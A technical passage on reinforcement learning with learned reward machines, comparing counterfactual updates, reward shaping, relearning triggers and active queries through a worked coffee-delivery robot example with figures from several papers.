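A filled cell can affect the robot long before the robot reaches it. Several training methods speed up learning by taking next states and rewards from the machine, even for machine states the agent is not in. These methods treat a filled cell the same as one supported by a trace, so the policy for carrying coffee can depend on a guess before the robot has picked up any coffee.

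### One real step, an update for every machine state

After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, u, a) towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate at the next pair. The learning rate α sets how far it moves. One step changes one estimate. In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues also proposed Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which changes one estimate for every machine state u. It moves each of them towards

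δr(u, σ) + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′), with u′ = δu(u, σ).

The move from s to s′ and the label σ come from the real step. The reward and the next machine state are what the machine would have produced from state u.

QRM saves a lot of exploration by using each step to train every machine state. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, ordinary Q-learning learns only that the office gives no reward in u0, while QRM also learns the way to the office for u1. With several tasks, QRM updates the states of every task's machine. In one example with three tasks and 13 machine states, a step taken while patrolling also trains the two delivery tasks. A badly filled cell in one machine therefore affects training even while the agent works on another task.

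*Reward Machines*, by Toro Icarte and colleagues, describes the later form of QRM, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). The two methods make the same updates when the estimates are stored in a table. After each step, CRM generates one experience per machine state and passes them all to the learner, which can be any that learns from steps its own policy did not choose. QRM needs a separate neural network for each machine state, whereas CRM trains a single network on the experiences for all states. With five machine states, four of every five stored experiences are synthetic. Because the states share one network, a wrong target for one state may also shift the estimates for others.

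*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) justifies these updates by noting that the machine state does not influence how the environment moves, so one observed move is a valid sample for all machine states. The proof that CRM converges to an optimal policy relies on the same fact. But this fact justifies only the part of the update that comes from the environment. The rest comes from a cell of the machine, and the proof guarantees a policy that is optimal for whatever machine the learner receives.

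In the 2026 paper, the environment's behaviour changes between phases, and a learned automaton predicts the current phase. If the prediction is wrong, a counterfactual update gives the same misleading sample to every state of the predicted phase. The method leaves these updates off by default.

### Mail before coffee

Suppose the robot enters the mail room before it has coffee. This step trains the value of entering the mail room in u0, the robot's current state, and also in u1, using the cell (u1, m), which no trace has crossed. The table shows the target of the second update once the estimates for later states have converged.

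| Content of (u1, m) | Value of entering the mail room with coffee |
|---|---|
| Stay in place | 0.9 · 0.81 = 0.729 |
| Reset | 0.9 · 0.349 = 0.314 |
| Rejecting sink | 0 |
| True task | 0.729 |

The 0.81 and 0.349 are the earlier values for walking on to the office and for fetching another coffee. The cell (u1, c) receives even more training, because the step in which the robot picks up its first coffee also counts as a second coffee for u1. This cell therefore affects training in every episode where the robot gets coffee.

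These early updates affect which mistakes the learner discovers. In their grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues start every estimate at 2, more than the reward any of the tasks can give, so the agent tends to try every action at least once. Under ordinary Q-learning, a robot with coffee would therefore test the mail room. With counterfactual updates, a sink that ends the episode and their learning rate of 0.5, three visits to the mail room without coffee lower the estimate for u1 from 2 to 1, 0.5 and then 0.25. From the coffee machine, entering the mail room on the third step is then worth about 0.20, compared with 0.478 for the clear route, so the robot may rule out the mail route before it carries coffee.

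After that, the agent enters the mail room with coffee only by accident. If it takes a random action on one step in ten and has four moves to choose from, it enters about once in every 40 times it passes an adjacent square. It must then still reach the office before the missing reward can contradict the machine.

The plant has the opposite effect when the machine stays in the same state. When the robot touches the plant before it has coffee, it learns that the plant square is a good place to be with coffee, because the square is near the office. Its early deliveries then go through the plant. JIRP also uses these updates, and there the missing reward soon produces a counterexample. Counterfactual updates therefore tend to expose a cell that is too permissive and hide one that is too strict.

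### Skipping unreachable machine states

The public code skips some of these updates. In *rm_environment.py*, a machine state u receives a counterfactual experience only if some machine state would have moved to u on the previous step. To check this, the code runs every state of the machine on the previous label, which means that it uses filled cells as well as observed ones. For the robot, with the sink as an ordinary state, these machine states pass:

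| Event on the previous step | Stay in place | Rejecting sink | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | u0, u1 | u0, u1, sink | u0, u1 |
| Coffee | u1 | u1, sink | u0, u1 |
| Mail | u0, u1 | sink | u0 |

When the robot without coffee walks from an empty square into the mail room, the first row applies, so u1 passes the filter under every convention. The filter therefore does not stop the update that uses the guess in (u1, m).

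On the next step, the robot leaves the mail room, and the third row applies. If the machine stays in place, u1 passes the filter, and the robot learns how to get from the mail room to the office with coffee. Under a reset, the filter blocks u1, although the update would have been accurate because the step out of the room produces the empty label, which is known to change nothing. The filter therefore keeps the update that relies on the guess and drops one that doesn't. This omission does not hurt a policy for the completed machine, in which u1 cannot occur at that square. But if the learner later finds out that mail is harmless, it will need estimates that have had no training.

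The filter also rules out states only briefly. With a machine that stays in place, only u1 passes right after the coffee event. One uneventful step later, the code again starts from all machine states, so u0 passes even though the robot has coffee. Every state also passes at the start of an episode. These extra updates are harmless in a fully observable environment, because the observed move is a valid sample for any machine state.

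Timed reward machines, whose transitions can also depend on clocks, need a stricter limit on synthetic experiences. *About Time* (2025) varies the clock readings and waiting times as well as the machine state, which would multiply these experiences, so it keeps only clock readings close to the real ones, typically less than 5 units away. A single step could still update a filled cell for several clock readings.

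### Updating only on events already seen in a state

LRM filters experience more strictly because its agents see only part of the environment, so a step that is possible in one machine state may be impossible in another. In the cookie domain, an agent that enters the green room and finds a cookie has learned nothing about the state that means "no cookie anywhere". Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore update the policy for machine state u only if the new label is in the prediction set N(u, σ), where σ is the previous label.

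For the robot, put the uneventful steps back into the traces. In u1, an empty label is followed by another empty label or by the office, so N(u1, { }) contains those two. Two steps taken before the robot has coffee show the effect:

- From an empty square, the robot enters the office. The office is in N(u1, { }), so the step also trains u1, which learns how to reach its reward.
- From an empty square, the robot enters the mail room. Mail is not in N(u1, { }), so u1 learns nothing.

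If the learner then adds a trace in which the robot visited the mail room before getting coffee, mail joins N(u0, { }) but not N(u1, { }). From then on, the step trains only u0, whereas the public code would have trained both u0 and u1.

This rule never uses an unobserved transition, because a label can enter N(u, σ) only if some trace was in u when that label arrived, and that trace passed through the cell for u and the label. As a result, the estimate for entering the mail room with coffee keeps its initial value. If that value is high, the robot will try the mail room, and if it is 0, the robot may go there only by accident. The initial value therefore does part of what a completion convention would do, at least until the robot reaches the cell and LRM considers relearning the machine.

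Toro Icarte and colleagues say that the rule only partly removes the bias, because it considers only whether a label is possible, not how likely it is. Suppose the cookie is equally likely to appear in either room. The agent finds it in the green room half the time in the state "cookie in one of the two rooms", but every time in the state "cookie in the green room". The rule lets steps from the second state train the first, which can make the green room look too promising.

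### Edges as training goals

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine's edges to divide the task into parts. Their hierarchical method, HRM, trains a separate small policy, called an option, for each pair of connected machine states, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. Each option receives a bonus when it makes the machine follow that option's edge.

A completion convention can add edges to a reward machine, and so add options. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave out self-loops in their experiments. Without self-loops, the robot's machine has two options, getting coffee and delivering it, if it stays in its current state on unseen events. A reset adds a third option, from u1 to u0, and the robot can earn that option's bonus by carrying coffee into the mail room. A sink adds two options whose goal is to fail. In hand-written machines, Toro Icarte and colleagues also leave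 out options that lead to known bad endings. It would be easy to do the same for a sink that the designer added, but not for a bad edge that a solver chose.

### Rewards computed from the machine alone

Counterfactual updates change which estimates a step trains. Automated reward shaping changes the reward itself, using the potentials introduced earlier. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, proposed computing them by value iteration on the machine, without looking at the environment. The method treats each label as an action that the agent could choose at will and repeats

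v(u) ← max over σ of [ δr(u, σ) + γ · v(δu(u, σ)) ]

until the values stop changing. Terminal states keep the value 0. For the robot with γ = 0.9, the office gives v(u1) = 1, and coffee gives v(u0) = 0.9. A sink that pays nothing has the value 0.

With potential Φ, the extra reward is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u). The natural choice might seem to be Φ = v, which gives higher potentials to states nearer to success. However, Camacho and colleagues and the later *Reward Machines* paper both set Φ = −v. Parac and colleagues use potentials that rise towards the accepting state, and so does *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe during training. The sign reverses the extra reward for an unseen event in u1:

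| Effect of the unseen event in u1 | Extra reward with Φ = v | Extra reward with Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Reset | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| Rejecting sink | −1 | +1 |

With Φ = v, the robot loses a little reward for each step without progress and a lot for entering the sink. With Φ = −v, it gains 0.1 for each step with coffee and 1 immediately for entering the sink. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that, oddly, breaking a decoration also earns a positive shaped reward in their own example. They cannot lower the potential of only the bad endings, because the method requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

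Both signs still lead to the same best policy. In the machine with a sink, with Φ = −v, the discounted rewards from the coffee machine add up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1 on the mail route and 1.478 on the clear route. With Φ = v, the totals are −1 and −0.522. The clear route's total is 0.478 higher in both cases, as it is without shaping. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), shaping preserves the best policy even if the potential is wrong, provided that terminal states have potential 0 when episodes are finite.

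The sign of Φ can still matter early in training. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. With Φ = −v, one counterfactual visit to the mail room raises the estimate for entering the sink from u1 to 0.5, while an ordinary step with coffee raises the estimate for that step only to 0.05. The robot then favors entering the sink until it learns how much reward it can collect by staying out. With Φ = v, the first visit lowers the estimate for entering the sink to −0.5.

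The guarantee is that shaping preserves the optimal policy of the completed machine. If that machine stays in the same state at the plant, the plant route remains the best under shaping, and the robot may find it sooner. Shaping gives no evidence that the plant cell is wrong, because the potentials come from that same cell.

Cells that the environment can never reach also affect the shaped rewards, because value iteration assumes that every label is available in every state. Suppose a solver has filled (u1, p) with a reward of 1 and a return to u1. Value iteration then finds v(u1) = 10 and v(u0) = 9, since the reward of 1 could repeat forever. With Φ = v, delivering the coffee yields a shaped reward of 1 − 10 = −9. This cell would affect every shaped reward even in a building with no plant. The best policy there is still to deliver the coffee, but the robot would have to learn it from misleading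 rewards.

The discount factor used to compute the potentials also matters. *RM-VLM* (2026), in which a language model writes the machine, recommends a smaller factor for value iteration than for the environment, because one machine transition usually takes many steps. The public code has separate settings for the two. With a machine discount factor of 0.5 and Φ = v, the potential of u0 is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The shaping reward for getting coffee then rises from 0 to 0.4, and the penalty for a reset rises from 0.19 to 0.55. The robot therefore gets a larger penalty for a loss of progress that may exist only in the convention.

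When detectors are noisy, Parac and colleagues average the potential over the machine states the agent might be in. If the robot is 80% sure that it has coffee, its potential is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.98. The potentials also change when a learner replaces its machine. The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy still holds when potentials change over time, but a new machine may also change the underlying rewards, and therefore the optimal policy.

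### Measured gains

The published gains are large, and most come from hand-written reward machines. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM on four office tasks, ten Minecraft tasks and ten tasks in a "water world", where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the office, QRM quickly learned an optimal policy for every task. Q-learning did not find an optimal policy within the 50,000 steps allowed, and the hierarchical baselines converged to worse policies.

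CRM beat the same learner without counterfactual experiences in all the experiments in *Reward Machines*. The clearest case was a simulated running robot that earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. By the end of training, it averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps with CRM and about 6 with HRM. With neither, the robot did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps. CRM helps less when progress in one machine state gives little information about progress in the others. A second task was a single run through five checkpoints with the reward at the end. HRM reached the goal in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and needed 120 steps in some runs.

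Results for shaping are mixed. Camacho and colleagues found that adding it to QRM helped in the office and Minecraft worlds but not in the water world, the only one of the three that used neural networks. In the later experiments, shaping again helped Q-learning and CRM on grids but made HRM worse, and it lowered the performance of every method in the multitask water world. *RECREG* reports that automated shaping made learning slightly unstable in one experiment and led to a suboptimal policy. In another, the agent learned the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward.

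*Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) extends CRM to tasks with two separate rewards. The experiments used a 5-by-5 grid with buttons A and B, with one reward for pressing A, B, B and the other for B, A, A. The learner had to find the whole set of best trade-offs between the two rewards, and each method ran for 50,000 steps with 30 random seeds. CRM learned faster than the baseline in every task that compared the two. When the agent could earn the first reward once and the second repeatedly, the baseline found only a couple of the best trade-offs, while CRM found them all.

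CRM's advantage over the baseline was smaller where the agent could repeat both sequences. CRM had higher average utility but took substantially more computing time, and the baseline finished with more distinct policies and a higher score on one quality measure. The designers had specified what each button does in every state, so these machines had no empty cells for CRM to train on. For example, pressing A after A, B returns the machine to the state it reaches after a single A, as the fallback rule would.

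There is less evidence from learned machines. JIRP combines a learned machine with counterfactual updates, and its baselines had neither, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. LRM is a closer test because Toro Icarte and colleagues trained policies on learned machines both with and without updates for the other machine states. The version with these updates, which included the prediction-set filter, learned faster but was less stable, perhaps partly because of the bias that the filter leaves in place.

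## Leaving the cell open and relearning when it is reached

A learner can leave a cell open and treat the agent's first visit to it as new data, instead of filling it with a sink, a loop or a reset before the agent has seen what the event does. An open cell still holds a provisional next state, because the agent has to keep acting. Learners differ in when they detect that the agent has reached an open cell.

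### LRM's alarm

LRM, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, compares each new label with the prediction set for the current machine state and the previous label. If the new label is outside the set, LRM adds the current trace to the data and searches for a new machine. It adopts the new machine only if its objective value on the enlarged data is lower than the old machine's. If LRM replaces the machine, the agent ends the episode and learns its policy from scratch.

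Observations that stay within the prediction sets never lead through an unobserved transition, so the agent cannot take one without triggering a search. LRM can also search when it doesn't need to. If the office were next to the coffee machine, for example, the robot could step straight from the coffee machine to the office. No trace contains that step, so LRM would start a search, even though the traces already determine the cell (u1, o).

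Suppose the robot carries its coffee into the mail room for the first time. Mail is not among the two labels in N(u1, { }), so it sets off the alarm on step 3. Adding mail to the set raises the score of each recorded step with an empty label in u1 from log 2 ≈ 0.69 to log 3 ≈ 1.10. Unless a different machine now scores lower, the old one stays in use with larger prediction sets, and mail in the same situation no longer sets off the alarm.

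The trace that LRM adds stops at the mail event, so it gives no evidence of what mail does. If LRM keeps the old machine, the next step sets off another alarm, because nothing has yet followed mail in the data, and the trace then grows by one label. If LRM replaces the machine, the episode ends in the mail room, and LRM needs another visit to get that evidence.

With the plant, the alarm is just as prompt, but the search may still return a machine that forgets the plant. LRM's objective scores predictions of events, not rewards. Touching the plant changes the reward at the office but has little effect on which events can follow, so a machine that forgets the plant may score as well as one that remembers it. Then the failed delivery only lowers the estimated reward of (u1, o) from 0.995 to 2/3.01 ≈ 0.66, which averages two different situations. Detectors that reported a successful delivery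 as an event would help, because remembering the plant would then improve the predictions. The cookie domain has such an event for eating a cookie.

Each alarm also triggers a new search for a reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues' local search takes up to two and a half minutes with a million recorded steps and 62 parallel workers. They list transferring policies from an old machine to a new one as an open problem.

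### Relearning on a contradiction

JIRP relearns only when an episode's rewards differ from those the machine predicts. Rule learners such as ISA instead relearn when a goal, dead-end or incomplete trace does not end in the corresponding kind of machine state.

The table compares the three checks on two episodes in which the robot already has coffee, assuming that neither event has occurred in u1 before and that the sink counts as the rejecting state.

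| Episode after coffee | Content of the cell | LRM relearns | JIRP relearns | Outcome check relearns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, office, reward 1 | stay in place | at the mail room | never | never |
| Mail, office, reward 1 | sink | at the mail room | after the episode | at the mail room |
| Plant, office, reward 0 | stay in place | at the plant | after the episode | at the office |
| Plant, office, reward 0 | sink | at the plant | never | at the plant |

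LRM's alarm depends only on the data, not on what the cell contains. JIRP relearns only when the cell is wrong and the robot has gone on to the office. The outcome check detects a wrong sink sooner, and without needing a delivery, because the episode continues after the machine signals failure. It also flags the sink at the plant, where the predicted rewards are right, because the episode continues there too.

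Prob-IRM cannot apply the outcome check directly because noisy detectors leave the machine's state uncertain. Parac and colleagues instead compute an error for each episode, the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome. They relearn when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold β and a minimum number of episodes has passed. The new machine must also score better than the old one.

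Averaging can hide a rare contradiction. The error is 0.05 if the machine gives the right outcome a probability of 0.95, but 3.0 if it gives that probability to the wrong outcome, as when the robot has walked through the plant and the machine is nearly sure of success. With β = 0.5, contradictions would have to make up about 15% of episodes to trigger relearning. A robot that takes the plant route every time triggers it as soon as the minimum number of episodes has been reached, but one that wanders into a harmless mail room once in a thousand episodes does not, unless the detectors are so reliable that a single wrong prediction produces a very large error.

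### What LRM's experiments test

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the whole loop of alarms, searches and policy learning in three small buildings where the agent sees only its current room. Two were the cookie and symbol domains. In the third, the agent must open two locked doors, whose keys are in random rooms, to reach a coffee. The agent's actions failed 5% of the time. The researchers used four standard deep-learning agents as baselines. One took the last ten observations as input, and the other three used recurrent neural networks as memory.

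LRM reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol domain. In the domain with locked doors, it did considerably better when it also trained the policies of other machine states. The baselines beat random behaviour but made little progress in any domain. The comparison favoured the baselines, since the graphs show the median of 30 LRM runs against the best result from any run of each baseline in each period.

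These results are weak evidence of how LRM handles unseen events, because the baselines have no machine and no version of LRM ran with the alarm switched off. In buildings this small, the initial 200,000 random steps probably covered most of the transitions the agent would later need. The alarm may have mattered most with the locked doors, because a random walker seldom opens both. A test of the alarm would withhold one event from the random phase, put it on the agent's best route, and compare LRM with and without relearning.

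### Errors that the agent finds and errors that it avoids

According to *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), a counterexample can show that a hypothesis is too restrictive or too general. A sink at the mail room is too restrictive, and a loop at the plant is too general. A learner that waits for rewards that contradict its machine finds these errors at very different speeds, because the machine also determines where the agent goes.

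*Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that knows how the environment's state changes but not what the rewards are. The agent follows the best policy for its current machine until it receives a reward that contradicts the machine. The paper proves that, with probability 1, the agent either earns the long-run average reward that the machine predicts or finds a counterexample.

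The stay-in-place machine predicts a value of 0.729 for the plant route, but the robot never earns that in the building. A counterexample therefore has to appear, and it does on the first delivery. An error of this kind off the best route may stay hidden, but the robot loses nothing because it has no reason to go there. The sink machine predicts 0.478 for the clear route, which is exactly what the robot earns. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a counterexample, and the robot keeps taking a route two steps longer than necessary.

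Random exploration can still find the sink's error, but slowly. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof relies on random exploration giving every action some minimum probability. For an agent that acts at random on one step in ten and has four moves, that minimum is 1 in 40, as in the earlier example. The mail room is three steps from the coffee machine, so if all three go against the learned policy, the robot takes them about once in 64,000 tries. JIRP needed about 150 episodes to converge in the office grid. If the robot collected one coffee in each, the chance of this detour in 150 episodes would be about 0.2%. This estimate assumes a settled policy, and the robot wanders more early in training.

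After the machine enters the sink, the robot still has to reach the office, but the machine gives it no incentive to go there. In JIRP, the robot has time to get there by accident because every episode runs for a fixed number of steps (1,000 in the office grid), regardless of the machine's state. The proof relies on this when it extends each sequence by one step.

The wrapper in *rm_environment.py* would remove that chance if the sink were a terminal state. It ends the episode when either the machine or the environment reaches an end, and reports both through a single flag. The robot would then stop in the mail room every time, producing the trace (c, m) with rewards 0, 0, which are exactly the rewards the machine predicts. The one trace that could refute the sink, (c, m, o) with a reward of 1, could never occur, however much the robot explored. A rule learner given these episodes might do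 worse still, because it could treat an episode that the machine had stopped as a recorded failure, and therefore as proof of the sink.

A counterexample does not always lead to the right repair. Suppose visiting the mail room and touching the plant both lead to the same sink, and the robot happens to make a delivery after visiting the mail room. A learner could keep every transition and write a reward of 1 into the sink's office cell. The machine would then also give a reward of 1 for deliveries made after touching the plant. The learner would have to change the transitions only once a second trace showed a reward of 0 at the office after the plant, because one cell cannot hold two different rewards.

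*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a paper on noisy rewards, formally distinguishes counterexamples that fit a machine with the same transitions but different rewards from structural ones, which require a machine with a different structure. It proves that, given long enough episodes, its learner almost surely finds a structural counterexample if one exists.

### No independent reward

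All these corrections need a reward that does not come from the machine. If a robot trains only on a machine learned from an expert's behaviour, as in the method of Shehab and colleagues, neither kind of error produces a counterexample. When the robot reaches the office after the plant, the machine gives its predicted reward of 1, so the robot takes the plant route on every delivery. The sink's error also persists, although it adds only the two extra steps.

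LRM's alarm would still work in this setting, because it compares events and needs no rewards. It could detect that the robot had touched something new while carrying coffee, but not whether touching it was allowed. That information would have to come from the environment or from a person who knows the task.

### Asking for the missing sequences

Rens and colleagues have the agent fill empty cells deliberately instead of waiting for its policy to reach them. When their L* learner lacks the rewards for an event sequence, it makes a membership query, which the agent answers by producing the sequence in the environment. Because actions sometimes fail, the agent first computes the behaviour most likely to succeed, or the one that needs the fewest steps on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability α, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. For α = 0.3, 13 attempts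 give a 99% chance of at least one success.

For the robot, L* would try every event in both machine states, and then at least one more event after each. It would therefore run (c, m, o) on purpose and get a reward of 1, and run (c, p, o) and get 0. It would fill in the mail cell correctly at once but get the plant cell wrong, because a robot that has touched the plant earns nothing for any single further event, just like a robot at the start. L* would therefore send (u1, p) to u0 at first, as JIRP's solver does after its first counterexample. It would need a longer sequence, such as (c, p, c, o), to discover that the damage is permanent.

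The method requires many queries. In the treasure-hunting task described earlier, Rens and colleagues' agent answered 835 membership queries on average and met 509 counterexamples while following its current best policy. The method also depends on restarting episodes. Restarting restores the plant in a simulator but not in a real office, and the only purpose of the query (c, p, o) is to see what happens when the robot touches the plant.

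To find errors that make the machine underestimate the reward the agent can reach, Rens and colleagues ask a domain expert for an average reward that the expert is sure is reachable. If the machine predicts a lower best average, it must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. They prove that the agent needs this random search at most as many times as the true machine has states. In one test, on a five-by-five grid, the best possible average reward was 0.1624 per step and the expert's value was 0.15. The first machine predicted less than 0.15, and a short random search led to a correct one.

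If an expert vouched for a discounted value of 0.55, the robot would discover that the sink machine is wrong, because that machine predicts only 0.478. If the expert vouched for 0.45, the robot would not discover the error and would keep its detour. If the expert asked for 0.65, the robot would search forever, because the true best value is 0.590.

In the 2026 version of their method, Shehab and colleagues direct the questions at the expert. Their learner first collects many machines that fit a set of short trajectories. It then looks for pairs of longer trajectories that end in the same place, where about half of the candidate machines put both trajectories in the same machine state and half put them in different ones. If the expert acts differently after the two trajectories, that single answer eliminates the half that put them in the same state.

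One test of this method used a warehouse robot that carries goods between two points while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 machines fitted the expert's behaviour over trajectories of three steps, and the learner kept 10,000 of them. When it compared 100 of these at a time, it found the correct machine, apart from the names of its states and labels, in all 15 trials by the time trajectories were 12 steps long. A learner that chose its questions at random had not found a useful one by length 20. In a second task, with four rooms to patrol, the active method stored 0.15 gigabytes of trajectory pairs, compared with 24.8 gigabytes for exhaustive search, and took about half as long.

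An expert's behaviour can show directly that two situations differ, but not that they are the same. After (c, p), an expert in the robot's building has nothing left to earn and acts at random, unlike after c or at the start. The learner must therefore add a separate state for the plant, which JIRP and L* reach only after longer sequences. After (c, m), the expert walks to the office, as it does after c alone. This doesn't prove that the two situations share a state, because different states can lead to the same behaviour. The learner settles the mail cell by elimination, ruling out u0 because an expert at the start would walk to the coffee machine.

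Asking an expert is also safer than trying events out, as long as the expert can describe what to do after touching the plant without touching it. If the learner has to watch real behaviour, somebody still has to touch the plant to produce the trajectory.

### Optimism and pessimism about the unknown

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the same problem with actions an agent had never tried, long before learned reward machines. R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, assumes that every insufficiently tried action leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. This encourages the agent to try such actions, and after enough tries the algorithm replaces the assumption with what it observed. MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try new actions. In its model,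 poorly covered actions lead to a halt state with a penalty, so a policy's value in the model is roughly a lower bound on its value in reality.

For the robot, MOReL's rule is a rejecting sink with a penalty on entry. R-max's rule matches none of the three conventions. If the fictitious state gives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, stepping off the coffee machine and back on has a value of 0.9 · 10 = 9, so the robot would try a second coffee before delivering anything, then mail, and then the plant. Staying in place is much less optimistic because it adds no reward for novelty, so the robot has a reason to try an unseen event only where it lies on a shortcut.

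Both algorithms keep a record of what they have not tried, which a completed reward machine usually lacks. Such a record would take one bit per cell, or eight bits for the robot, and would let the learner raise an alarm as LRM does, whatever convention fills the cells.

### A rule for each event

Nothing forces a designer to treat all unseen events alike. Let q be the probability that an event is harmless, G the gain from ignoring it if it is harmless, and L the loss from ignoring it if it is forbidden. Ignoring the event is better when

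q · G > (1 − q) · L, or equivalently q > L / (G + L).

Avoiding the event gives the robot the clear route's 0.478 whether the event is harmless or forbidden. Compared with that, the robot gains the difference between the shorter route and the clear one if it ignores a harmless event, and loses the whole 0.478 if it ignores a forbidden one.

| Event after coffee | Gain G | Loss L | Ignore if q is above |
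|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 0.590 − 0.478 = 0.112 | 0.478 | 0.81 |
| Plant | 0.729 − 0.478 = 0.251 | 0.478 | 0.66 |
| Plant, with damage worth 2 deliveries | 0.251 | 2.478 | 0.91 |

On task reward alone, the rule allows more risk at the plant than at the mail room, because the plant's shortcut is longer. Using an overall rate of harmless events makes this worse. In the earlier office grid example, 12 of the 14 cells left empty (86%) were harmless. A designer who used that figure for both events would ignore both, and the robot would walk through the plant.

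The designer has to judge each event separately to apply the rule. If the designer thinks mail is harmless with probability 0.95, the expected gain from ignoring it is 0.107 and the expected loss is 0.024, so mail should leave the machine in u1. If the designer thinks the plant is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, the expected gain is 0.125 and the expected loss is 0.239, so the plant should lead to a failure state. Both choices match the true task. The robot's reward doesn't include damage to the plant, which would strengthen the case for the failure state.

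If the robot still receives the true reward, it can correct a mistake after one failure, while a shortcut that works brings a gain on every delivery. With n deliveries ahead, trying the shortcut is worthwhile if q > L / (n·G + L). For n = 100, the threshold falls to 0.04 for mail and 0.02 for the plant, or 0.09 with the damage included. Trying an unseen event is nearly always worthwhile under these conditions, unless the harm is large or permanent. This assumes that the learner draws the right conclusion from one failure, but JIRP and L* both need further traces to do so.

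If the machine is the only source of reward, the robot never learns of the mistake and repeats it on every delivery. Gain and loss then both grow with n, so the thresholds in the table apply unchanged.
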